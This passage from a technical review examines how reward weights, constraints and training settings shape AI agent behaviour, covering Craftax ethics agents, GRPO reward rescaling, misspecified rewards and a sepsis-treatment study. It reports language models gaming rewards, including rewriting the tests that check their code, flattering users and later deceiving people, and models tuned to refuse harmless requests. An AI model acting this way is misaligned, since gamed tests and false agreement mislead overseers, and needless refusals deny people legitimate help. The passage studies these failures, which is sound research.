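| Violations per 1,000 steps | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Episodes with more than one kill | 0.4% | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| Worst-decile mean | 1.04 | 1.14 | 2.20 |

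Each agent played about 2,400 episodes, so its worst tenth is about 240 episodes. For the per-episode agent, about ten of these had two kills and the rest had one, which gives the mean of 1.04. This agent still killed something in about half of its episodes (the paper's tables give both 48% and 56%), which its limit allowed.

The weighted-sum agent committed violations nearly twice as often, so part of its worse tail comes from its position on the shared curve. A heavier ethical weight reduced its worst-decile mean to 1.18, with a return of 32.9.

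The Lagrangian agent makes a fairer comparison, because its return and violation rate almost match those of the per-episode agent. Out of 2,400 episodes, the per-episode agent had about 10 with more than one kill and the Lagrangian agent had about 30. The margins of error for their worst-decile means only just meet, at 0.97 to 1.11 for the per-episode agent and 1.11 to 1.17 for the Lagrangian agent. The per-episode utility kept kills within the limit more reliably than the average limit did, but only slightly.

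The per-episode agent might have done better because it could see its running totals. To check, the researchers gave the same totals to control agents trained on a weighted sum. At a return of 32.5, these had a worst-decile mean of 1.12, close to the 1.18 of the ordinary weighted-sum agent at 32.9. The extra information seems to have made little difference without the per-episode objective. The returns do not match exactly, but the control agents gave up more points than the per-episode agent and still did slightly worse in the worst decile.

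Raising the per-episode limit from one kill to two and then four increased the worst-decile mean from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10, but did not improve mean return, which went from 34.2 to 34.0 and 33.2. Singh and colleagues suggest that the first kill accounts for most of the incentive.

### Sustainability, self-defence and a fitted utility

The gap was wider on Sustainability. At a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst 10% of episodes, while the Lagrangian agent averaged 3.73. The per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10% of all episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent.

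The two figures for the per-episode agent cannot both come from a single pool of episodes, because if 10% of episodes had at least two violations, the worst tenth would average at least two. Both figures can be correct if they are averages over three seeds that behaved very differently, and one training run on this dilemma did collapse.

Proportional Force turned out not to be a dilemma. Even without ethical training, the agent killed distant enemies only about once in 200 episodes, so the four methods had almost nothing to prevent.

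A utility function fitted to past behaviour is least reliable for rare, severe harms that are missing from the data. Besides writing a utility function by hand, the researchers fitted one to preferences. They collected episodes from trained agents, labelled the better episode in each pair using a rule of their own, and trained a small neural network to reproduce the labels. On No Killing, agents trained with the fitted utility earned 31.1 points, against 30.9 with the handwritten formula at zero tolerance. On Proportional Force, no episode in the data had more than one violation, so the network had to extrapolate to anything worse. For an episode worth 40 points, it gave three violations a score of −21.9 and one violation −26.2, which ranks the worse episode higher. Agents trained on it lost about 1.5 points and were no safer.

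All these results come from one game and only three seeds. Also, at the study's discount factor of 0.99, the step-by-step rewards don't add up exactly to the episode's utility. Singh and colleagues estimate that this biases the return by up to three or four points, which is more than the differences in return between the agents they compared.

### Worse tails in simulated robots

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods on three simulated robot navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The limit applied to the average cost, and the worst-decile cost ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times that limit.

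Most of these agents also exceeded the limit on average, so an ordinary safety report would have flagged them. The exceptions were the agents with an average cost of 19, but they performed poorly, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best methods. On the navigation task tested most thoroughly, neither heavier penalties nor tail-based penalties solved the problem. Return fell towards zero while the worst-decile cost stayed above about 130.

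The results were better for simulated running robots, whose cost was the number of steps they spent above a speed limit. Several methods kept the worst-decile cost within its limit while achieving a good return, including some that penalised only average cost. Controlling the worst episodes therefore doesn't always require an objective aimed at them, and such an objective isn't always enough. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this control depends on whether the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. The running robots could, as could the Craftax agents, which had the option of growing plants.

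Counting safe episodes also doesn't show how harmful the unsafe ones are. In a navigation test with two hazards, one agent stayed within the cost limit of 25 in 94 of 100 episodes, but its worst 10 episodes had an average cost of 116. The six episodes over the limit must have averaged at least 177.

### Safe answers that cancel unsafe ones

Language models show a more direct kind of offsetting. Developers can train a model to be helpful while keeping the average harmfulness of its answers below a limit. A second model scores each answer, giving positive scores to unsafe answers and negative scores to safe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two prompts. If one answer scores −10 and the other scores 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though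 the second answer is unsafe. They call this safety compensation.

To fix this, they replace every negative cost with zero, so a very safe answer earns no credit. They tried this on two small language models.

| Model and training | Average cost | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, average limit | −12.5 | 9% |
| Alpaca-7B, no credit for safe answers | −13.9 | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, average limit | −6.9 | 23% |
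| Llama 3.2 3B, no credit for safe answers | −12.4 | 9% |

With the average limit, both models easily met the target but still gave many unsafe answers. Training and scoring used the same kind of cost model, which may make the results in all four rows look better than they are. On a different mix of prompts, GPT-4 rated 51% of the first model's answers safe and 72% of the second's.

Even without the credit, training does not account for how concentrated the harm is. Ten answers with a harm score of 1 each still count the same as one with a score of 10. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a family of measures that can treat these cases differently. To calculate one, an analyst ranks the outcomes from mildest to worst, gives each rank a weight and adds up the weighted scores. Equal weights give the mean, and spreading all the weight evenly over the worst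 tenth gives the worst-decile mean. Varying these weights shows whether the choice of measure changes which agent looks safest.

### When the average is the right measure

Singh and colleagues accept that averages suit quantities that offset each other, such as power use or bandwidth, but argue that ethical harms are different because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. That is true, but it does not show that the average is the wrong measure. Ten dead cows add the same amount to the average harm whether they die in one episode or in ten. If every victim matters equally and nothing else depends on how the deaths are grouped, Steady and Erratic are equally bad.

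Whether to average results before or after measuring their utility depends on who experiences the episodes. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends calculating the utility of the average result when one user experiences many episodes, and averaging the utilities of individual episodes when each has a different user. For example, a hospital patient who receives a treatment once does not benefit from other patients' good results.

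It also matters when harm grows faster than the number of incidents. In Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, three workers share three jobs that expose them to a toxic substance. On the most toxic job, the most experienced worker absorbs about 17.5 units a day and the least experienced 56. Harm rises steeply at around 25 units in a day or 400 in a month. The researchers trained one scheduling policy for each way of applying the utility function:

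- Applied to each day, it kept the workers on the jobs that suited their skills. At 17.5 units a day, the most experienced worker would stay below the daily threshold but reach about 525 units in a month.
- Applied to each month, it rotated the jobs and kept all three workers near 400, though some days went over the daily threshold.
- Applied to the average month, it protected the two more experienced workers and "sacrificed" the third.

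The order of calculation seems to have caused this transfer of harm, since the monthly and average-month policies used the same utility function and weights. But the researchers trained each policy with a different algorithm, which may account for part of the difference.

The example also shows that a per-episode measure depends on what counts as an episode. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson asks whether 155 deaths in one train accident are worse than 155 deaths in a hundred road accidents over four months. On one definition of catastrophe discussed there, the answer depends on whether the road deaths count as one outcome or many. The Craftax agents' episodes lasted about 330 steps on average. If they had lasted 1,000, the per-episode agent's rate of 1.7 kills per 1,000 steps would have put it over its limit of one on average. An auditor can check whether episode length affects the result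 by recalculating the worst-decile mean over longer periods, such as all of a vehicle's trips in a month.

People do not always think that concentrated harm is worse. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed surveys that asked people to choose between risks to groups. In 13 of the 19 results it lists, people preferred the option with a chance of many deaths at once. Three results showed the opposite and three were mixed. The questions were hypothetical, and the wording could reverse the answers. When one well-known question described the outcomes as deaths, 78% of people chose the gamble, but when it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option.

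Avoiding large disasters can also conflict with sharing risk fairly, as Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose two people face independent risks that add up to one expected death. If one person bears the whole risk, that person dies and the other is safe. If each has a 50% chance of dying, they share the risk equally, but there is a 25% chance that both die. A penalty on the worst episodes would favour putting the whole risk on one person.

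## Why can a heavier weight on a goal fail to deliver more of it?

If training always found the best policy, raising the weight on a goal would provably produce at least as much of it. Trained agents sometimes produce less, and an analyst can use this theorem to help find out why.

### What exact optimisation guarantees

For any policy π, let f(π) be the expected amount of the goal, such as injuries avoided, and let g(π) be the rest of the weighted score. Suppose π₁ is the best policy at weight w₁ and π₂ is the best at a higher weight w₂. At its own weight, each must score at least as well as the other:

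g(π₁) + w₁·f(π₁) ≥ g(π₂) + w₁·f(π₂)

g(π₂) + w₂·f(π₂) ≥ g(π₁) + w₂·f(π₁)

Adding the two lines and cancelling g leaves (w₂ − w₁)·(f(π₂) − f(π₁)) ≥ 0. Since w₂ is larger than w₁, f(π₂) cannot be smaller than f(π₁).

The proof holds for any environment and for a neural network of any size, as long as training finds the best policy that the network can represent. The other weights must also keep the same ratios to each other. Even then, the amount of the goal achieved may stay flat as its weight rises, as it does between switching points.

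If performance on a goal falls as its weight rises in a sweep, training may have missed the best policy. Perhaps this happened when the ethical cost made EthicAR's simpler versions more dangerous to others. The drop may also be noise from too few seeds, or the sweep may measure something other than what the reward measures.

An analyst can narrow down the cause by scoring both agents with both reward functions. If the agent trained at the lower weight earns more under the reward with the heavier weight than the agent trained on that reward, training failed to find the optimum. If each agent outscores the other on the reward it was trained on, the rewarded quantity did not fall, so the loss must be in something the reward measures badly.

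### Rewards that training rescales

Language-model training often alters the effect of the weights before the model learns anything from them. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, typically between 4 and 16. The software adds up each answer's weighted rewards and converts the total into an advantage:

advantage = (answer's total − group average) / group standard deviation

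Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Only differences within the group count, so a reward's influence depends on how much it varies there. For uncorrelated rewards, this influence is the reward's weight times its standard deviation within the group.

Suppose safety has a weight of 0.6 and helpfulness 0.4. Nearly all the answers to a prompt are about equally safe, so the safety scores have a spread of 0.05, while the helpfulness scores have a spread of 0.30. Safety then has an influence of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and helpfulness has four times as much, 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12, despite its lighter weight. Helpfulness would have more influence even at weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness. The safety weight would have to be six times the helpfulness weight for the two to have equal influence.

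If every answer in a group earns a reward in full, that reward has no influence, whatever its weight, because it doesn't vary between answers. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows that when no reward varies within the group, every advantage is zero and learning stalls.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of a weight. If the answers in a group are equally helpful and differ only in safety, doubling the safety weight doubles both the differences in reward and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The model would learn the same thing from that group whether the safety weight was 0.1 or 0.9. The weights matter only in groups where at least two rewards vary.

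Correlations between rewards also matter. *CorrGRPO* (2026) sets out how the variance of the total includes a term for each pair of rewards. Suppose safer answers tend to be less helpful, with a correlation of −0.5. The correlation between safety and the advantage is then proportional to 0.03 − 0.5 × 0.12 = −0.03, so safer answers get lower advantages on average, even though safety has 60% of the weight. In this example, that happens whenever the correlation between safety and helpfulness is below −0.25.

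Because each prompt has its own divisor, training no longer maximises the weighted sum the designer specified, and the theorem does not cover the resulting policy. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) examines training with a main reward and a lighter auxiliary one. Changing the weights affected when the auxiliary reward became dominant, but not the final result. According to its analysis, the largest safe auxiliary weight differs between prompts and is zero for some, so no positive weight is safe for a set that includes such prompts.

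### Separate rescaling and moving weights

One remedy is to rescale each reward before adding them up. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposed this to stop high-variance rewards from dominating, and Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA developed a similar method in *GDPO* (2026). In their example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives an answer an advantage of 0.71 when the other answer fails both tests, whether it passes one test or both. With separate rescaling, an answer that passes both gets 1.41. The designer's weights then multiply the rescaled rewards, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce influences in that ratio if the rewards are uncorrelated and both vary.

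Even so, changing the weights had little effect over much of the range that Liu and colleagues tested. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, the first two reductions changed the share of over-long answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently increase that share, which rose clearly only at 0.25.

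Liu and colleagues attribute this to some goals being easier to meet than others. Writing short answers is much easier than writing correct ones, and training a smaller model maximised the length reward within about 100 steps. They then gave length points only to correct answers. After this change, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of over-long answers. With GDPO at full weight, the change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. An ethical version of this reward would give helpfulness points only to safe answers.

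Rescaling each reward separately can also magnify noise. In an example from *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a model has nearly mastered one reward, and the remaining differences of 0.05 in that reward are random. Rescaling turns them into advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a real difference in the other reward. The paper's method, stage-aware weighting, sets each weight in proportion to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward loses weight as the model masters it. On a tool-use benchmark, adding this method to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% for one model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a larger one. *DVAO* (2026) also shifts weight towards rewards that vary more.

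Weighting each reward by its ratio of spread to mean could work poorly for rare harms. Suppose the safety reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and the ratio for helpfulness stays at 0.5. When half the answers are safe, safety gets 67% of the weight. When 99% are safe, it gets 17%, even if the remaining 1% includes the most dangerous answers. The method from He and colleagues lets designers multiply the weights by fixed priorities, but the weights still change during training, so an analyst should record their actual values at each stage.

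In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust weights using each goal's gradient, the change that goal would make to the network parameters. A goal gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the other goals' gradients. They trained a model on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared the results with those from three sets of fixed weights.

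Among the fixed weights, raising the weight on accuracy did not reliably raise accuracy. With GRPO, accuracy weights of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.5 gave accuracies of 83.5%, 83.0% and 83.6%. With another algorithm, RLOO, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.0% and then 81.5% as the weight rose. These differences are small and may be noise.

The gradient method soon cut the conciseness weight to about 0.2, below all the fixed settings. Yet with GRPO its answers averaged 650 tokens, compared with 831 to 861 for the fixed weights, at about the same accuracy. The answers may have been shorter because the timing of the weights matters as well as their size. When Lu and colleagues tried two other models in which shortening answers reduced accuracy, the gains were limited.

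The gradient method has a drawback for ethical goals because it does not start from anyone's priorities and can lower a goal's weight for conflicting with the others. Separate rescaling also has limits. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training caregiver agents, points out that GDPO treats safety as one reward among five. A conversation that scores 8 for reaching its goal but violates safety can therefore get a higher advantage than a safe one that scores 5.

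### When more weight on syntax made syntax worse

The clearest case of a weight backfiring comes from a task with no ethical content. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, July 2026) studies language models that turn written descriptions of business processes into flow diagrams. Automated checks score each diagram from 0 to 1 for syntax (whether it follows the rules of the notation), readability, and fidelity to the process described. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, or −1 if the diagram is invalid.

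The experiment covered 48 configurations, which combined two models, two starting points, six reward functions and an optional restriction on the output. The restriction applies only after training, so the 48 configurations probably come from 24 training runs. The training algorithm is a relative of GRPO. Like GRPO, it rescales rewards within groups, which in this experiment contain four diagrams each.

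The table covers models that first learned from example diagrams. It compares equal weights with 60% on one score and 20% on each of the others. The last two columns apply the test from the start of this section, using the published averages over 105 test descriptions to calculate the reward both models would receive with the 60% weight.

| Model and emphasised score | Score, equal weights | Score, 60% weight | Reward earned by equal-weights model | Reward earned by 60% model |
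|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, syntax | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Llama, readability | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Llama, fidelity | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.68 | −0.40 |
| Qwen, syntax | 0.888 | 0.881 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, readability | 0.923 | 0.946 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, fidelity | 0.567 | 0.548 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Giving syntax 60% of the weight lowered Llama's syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662. In five of the six runs that emphasised one goal, the model trained with equal weights would earn more under the emphasised reward than the model trained on it. Those five runs did not find the best policy, so the drops are weak evidence of which behaviour the weights favour. Llama's fidelity run did worst, with only 38 valid diagrams out of 105.

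Rombach and colleagues suggest two reasons. When one score dominates the reward and the candidate diagrams hardly differ on it, the comparison within a group may become mostly noise. The three scores also depend on the same diagram, so optimising heavily for one can damage the structure all three need. Both explanations are plausible, and recording each score's spread within groups would help test the first.

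The drop may also be due to chance, because each configuration seems to have had only one training run. Two mathematically identical versions of the equal-weights reward gave Llama syntax scores of 0.926 and 0.869. The drop to 0.662 is more than four times that gap, but Llama also fell to 0.664 with equal weights when it had not first learned from examples. Its readability and fidelity scores were almost the same in both cases too. Training may therefore sometimes end in the same bad outcome, and the heavier syntax weight may only have made that outcome more likely.

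The penalty for invalid diagrams also had the unexpected effect of keeping Qwen's diagrams varied, although slightly more of them were invalid (4 instead of 1). Without the penalty, Qwen produced nearly the same simple structure for every description, with a syntax score of 0.750 that barely varied. Yet under the reward that includes the penalty, the repetitive model would earn about 0.74 and the varied model 0.72. The repetitive diagrams scored no worse, so the reward failed to capture what a user would want.

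The set-up applies to ethics, since safety training also adds several scores together and rescales them within groups, but the specific numbers do not. A developer who raises the weight on a harm should check that the harm actually falls, and repeat the check for each model, because Llama and Qwen responded differently. Rombach and colleagues' advice to start with equal weights does not apply to ethics, because giving equal weight to two kinds of harm is a moral judgement, whereas equal weights for diagrams are a technical default.

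### When the reward measures the wrong thing

Even with perfect training, a heavier weight can produce less of the goal if the reward contains a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. The theorem then guarantees only more of the proxy.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic study of this problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on the faulty rewards, scored them on the reward they defined as the true one, and varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

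Four of the nine rewards were misweightings, which have the right terms in the wrong proportions. They put too little weight on smooth acceleration, lane changes, public health, or smooth movement in the game. In this small sample, larger networks got worse true results with only one of the misweightings, the one that underweighted lane changes, but with four of the five rewards that measured the wrong thing or only part of the right thing.

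Training time mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, the misweighted reward looked harmless as the network grew, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A misweighting that looks harmless as one measure of capability increases can therefore still do harm as another increases.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was a short average journey, but the reward used average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged. Suppose nine cars drive on the motorway at 25 metres per second while a tenth stays stopped on the slip road. The average speed is 22.5, but the tenth car's passengers never arrive. If the tenth car merges and all ten drive at 20, the average falls to 20. Putting more weight on average speed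 would only strengthen the agent's incentive to stop.

Four of the five harmful rewards produced an abrupt change of this kind at some network size, and tests of less capable agents gave little warning of it. The faulty and true rewards were also positively correlated in most cases, so checking whether they generally agreed would usually not have revealed the problem. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but each detector did poorly on at least one of the five sets of policies.

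Some of the "true" rewards are debatable. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because early restrictions are politically damaging. In the diabetes simulation, the larger agents lowered the medical risk but used more insulin, so they did worse on the true reward, which was based on the patient's expected cost. Someone who cared mainly about health would judge both cases differently.

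Since 2022, researchers have found similar behaviour in language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases in which models earn higher scores by writing longer answers, agreeing with the user, inventing plausible reasoning or rewriting the tests that check their code. It also describes evidence that models trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts can later deceive people in other tasks. Adjusting a weight would not fix a reward that can be earned in these ways. If a grader gives higher safety scores to answers with long disclaimers, a heavier safety weight will produce more disclaimers.

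### Safety weights in language models

A language model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. Any test of a safety weight therefore needs to measure both how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the usual pattern, in which aggressive safety tuning causes needless refusals and tuning for usefulness makes the model less safe.

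A simple model shows how the weights produce this trade-off. Suppose a harmful answer costs w_s, a needless refusal costs w_o, and the language model can only estimate the probability p that a request is harmful. Answering has an expected cost of p·w_s and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)·w_o, so the best policy refuses when

p > w_o / (w_s + w_o)

Suppose 800 out of 1,000 requests look 2% likely to be harmful, 100 look 30% likely and 100 look 80% likely. If these estimates are accurate, 126 of the requests are harmful and 874 are harmless.

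| Safety weight ÷ refusal weight | Refuses when p is above | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | 16 | 90 |
| 60 | 1.6% | 0 | 874 |

Raising the safety weight never reduces safety, as the theorem requires, but raising it too far can make the model refuse everything. The model's behaviour stays the same between ratios of about 2.3 and 49, and the blanket refusals start just above 49. A developer who saw no effect from repeated increases could pass that point without noticing, because the harmful-answer rate would improve.

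Published sweeps of a safety weight that report both rates are hard to find. One of the closest experiments is in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains a model that handles text and images to ask clarifying questions when a request might be dangerous. Its reward is

R = w_s·(safe answer) + w_h·(helpfulness) − w_o·(refusing a harmless request) + w_e·(asking few questions)

In early experiments with w_s and w_o about equal, the model swung between refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe answers. The researchers give no rates, so the size of the swings is unknown. After these experiments, they made w_s much larger than w_o. They also found that efficiency rewards borrowed from earlier systems discouraged clarifying questions at risky moments, so they kept the efficiency weight, w_e, small.

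*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares versions of a small language model trained with different weights on harmlessness and helpfulness. The version with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 firmly refuses a harmful sexual request, while one with a lower weight gives a reply that still risks harm. This is the expected effect of a higher weight, but one example cannot show how often either version refuses harmless requests.

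In the simple model, changing the weights cannot improve both columns of the table at once. Both can improve if the language model gets better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and two studies worked on this ability instead. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a safety reward for harmful prompts and a separate task reward for harmless and ambiguous ones. This balanced safety and refusals better than a single preference score for all prompts did.

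Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, started from an early version of the study's model, which had been trained on example answers but not yet with the competing rewards. On harmful prompts, they rewarded it for exploring the harmful interpretation in its private reasoning and for then giving a safe answer. The maximum reward was 0.3 for the reasoning and 1 for safety. In their first attempt, they added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole response. The safety of the answers levelled off early, but the reasoning became more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful.

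The smaller reward seems to have driven the later stages of training, as expected under GRPO, the algorithm Kim and Kumar used. Once nearly all the answers to a prompt are safe, their safety rewards barely differ, so differences in the reasoning reward determine most of the advantage. To address this, Kim and Kumar applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning and the safety reward only to the answer, rather than raising the safety weight. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusals among the open models of its size that they tested, and performed about as well as a seven-billion-parameter model.

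## How much depends on random seeds and technical settings?

Two agents trained with the same reward weights can treat people differently because their engineers chose different technical settings, or only a different seed.

### Settings that change the size of a penalty

A small change in the discount factor γ can determine whether a penalty for delayed harm works. Suppose a shortcut earns an agent 3 points at once and causes an injury 100 steps later, with a penalty of 10. At γ = 0.99, the delayed penalty counts as 3.7 points, which outweighs the gain. At γ = 0.98, it counts as 1.3 points, so the agent still gains from the shortcut unless the designer raises the penalty to about 23. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) notes that an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 will not plan more than about 20 steps ahead. At that setting, the penalty would have to exceed 500 points to outweigh the gain.

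Discounting applies once per step, so the length of a step matters too. The AI Clinician, a 2018 system for treating sepsis, had a penalty of 100 for a patient's death and a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, point out that this penalises late deaths almost as much as early ones. The system worked in four-hour steps, so a death three days later is 18 steps away and still counts at 83% of the full penalty. With one-hour steps and the same γ, it would be 72 steps away and count at just under half. Keeping the same discount per hour would require a γ of about 0.9975.

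Readers often cannot make this calculation for published systems. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars in detail. Only one fully reported the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. All eight teams that described their reward design had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way may suit only the technical settings used during that tuning.

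It is unclear whether harm should be discounted at all. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) finds no obvious reason to discount moral value over time, although distant consequences are harder to predict. Patterson and colleagues recommend measuring performance without discounting when the discount is only part of the algorithm. An auditor can likewise count every injury in full, whenever it happens. However, raising the discount factor γ is not always safer. In a small grid world in *MONA* (2025), agents were more likely to exploit a flaw in their reward when they optimised over a longer horizon.

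An exploration bonus, also called an entropy bonus, is a reward for acting unpredictably, which keeps an agent trying alternatives during training. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a safe action and a harmful one, and the safe action is Δ points better after penalties. If the bonus has weight τ, the best policy chooses the harmful action with probability

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/τ))

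With Δ at 2 points, the probability of the harmful choice is 2% when τ is 0.5, 12% when τ is 1 and 27% when τ is 2. Doubling τ has the same effect as halving every reward and penalty, so when there is a bonus, the overall size of the weights matters as well as their ratios. In this example, the harmful choice disappears if the engineers make the finished agent always take its most probable action, so an auditor should test the agent in the form people will use. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026), a study of agents that choose doses in early drug trials, found that the bonus and the batch size affected the balance between stable training, safety and accuracy.

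Reward clipping can remove the effect of a weight. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes how an early agent for Atari video games clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Eating a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* can earn 1,600 points, but the agent received 1, so it learned to collect rewards often, whatever their size. Suppose a delivery robot's penalties were 5 for a bump and 500 for a death. Clipping would reduce both to 1, and the robot would choose one death over two bumps. Testing penalties for a death from 1 to 500 would then show no effect on its behaviour.

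*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes reward clipping and artificial discounting as two ways of changing an agent's objective to make learning easier. Van Hasselt's team replaced clipping with adaptive rescaling, which preserved differences in reward size without lowering overall performance.

### Memory and accumulated harm

The Craftax agents needed running totals to keep within their allowance of violations. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about fairness, which often depends on earlier decisions. Suppose an agent gives one appointment a day to one of two equally needy patients. If it remembers who came yesterday, it can alternate, so each patient has had five appointments after ten days. Without memory, the fairest it can do is toss a coin each day, which leaves an average gap of about 2.5 appointments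 over the same period. No weight on fairness can close that gap, because the agent doesn't know who has had fewer appointments.

A complete record of past benefits can make learning too hard, because the number of possible histories keeps growing. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older benefits less weight, which keeps the total within fixed bounds. The rate at which this weight falls is another technical setting with ethical consequences, because it determines how long a patient gets priority for a past disadvantage.

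### The 2020 sepsis study

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) reports the fullest test of such settings in medicine. It studies sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the right doses. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can harm the heart and blood vessels.

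Researchers cannot let an untested agent experiment on patients, so they train it on hospital records. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, the main difficulty with this is that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the records only partly capture.

Lu's team used the records of 7,956 intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2012, covering up to the first 72 hours of each stay. At each step the agent chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible treatments. A neural network called an encoder condensed the patient's history into a list of numbers, and a second network estimated the return of each treatment. In the baseline version, the reward was the change in the patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days.

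The researchers then changed one part of the design at a time, and also tested some combinations of changes. For each version, they trained five policies with different seeds and kept the one with the highest estimated value. They could not tell which version would save the most lives, so they compared how often each policy recommended each treatment for patients in the test data.

| Design choice | Baseline | Alternative | Effect on recommendations |
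|---|---|---|---|
| Past treatment | Included | Omitted | Average vasopressor dose up 1.6 to 1.8 times, fluid dose up 1.7 to 3.1 times |
| Time bins | 1 hour | 4 hours | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluids alone 34% less often |
| Reward | Immediate change in risk of death | Survival and condition at the end of the stay | High fluid doses more often |
| Encoder | LSTM | GRU | Fluids more often |

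Without past treatment in its data, the agent recommended vasopressors at every step for every patient, which Lu and colleagues call obviously harmful. They attribute this to doctors holding back from patients who have already had a lot of treatment and who also tend to do worse. An invented example shows how this can mislead an agent. Suppose a dose has no effect. Of 100 patients with little past treatment, 80 get the dose and 10% die whether or not they get it. Of 100 with a lot of past treatment, 20 get the dose and 30% die, again regardless of the dose. Altogether, 14 of the 100 patients who get the dose die, compared with 26 of the 100 who do not. To an agent that cannot distinguish the two groups, the dose would appear to nearly halve deaths.

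All three earlier sepsis studies that used this type of algorithm had left out past treatment. Whether to include it is the only choice on which the 2020 results give clear guidance. There is no medical or statistical reason to prefer either encoder, since the LSTM and the GRU are similar standard designs for summarising a sequence. Yet the choice between them changed both the recommendations and the effect of other settings. Four-hour bins led to more high vasopressor doses with the LSTM but more high fluid doses with the GRU. With the GRU, omitting past treatment led to maximum doses of both drugs most of the time.

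The long-term reward included a constant C, a weight with a clear ethical meaning, which set the balance between how long patients survived and how well their organs were working at the end of the stay. Only survival time mattered when C was large, while small values made the condition of patients who lived more than a year matter a lot. Recommendations varied considerably with C, and at C = 100 the agent gave the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time.

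These policies also varied much more between seeds than the baseline did. Because the published comparison shows one selected policy for each value of C, some of the apparent effect of C may come from the seeds. Differences in training and selection may also affect the comparison with the short-term reward. The researchers trained with that reward for 15,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for the long-term rewards, and selected the best policy by a different method.

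Even the baseline gave different vasopressor recommendations with different seeds, although the estimated values of the policies were similar. The estimates therefore gave no basis for choosing between the policies, and picking the one with the highest estimate of the five could change patients' treatment.

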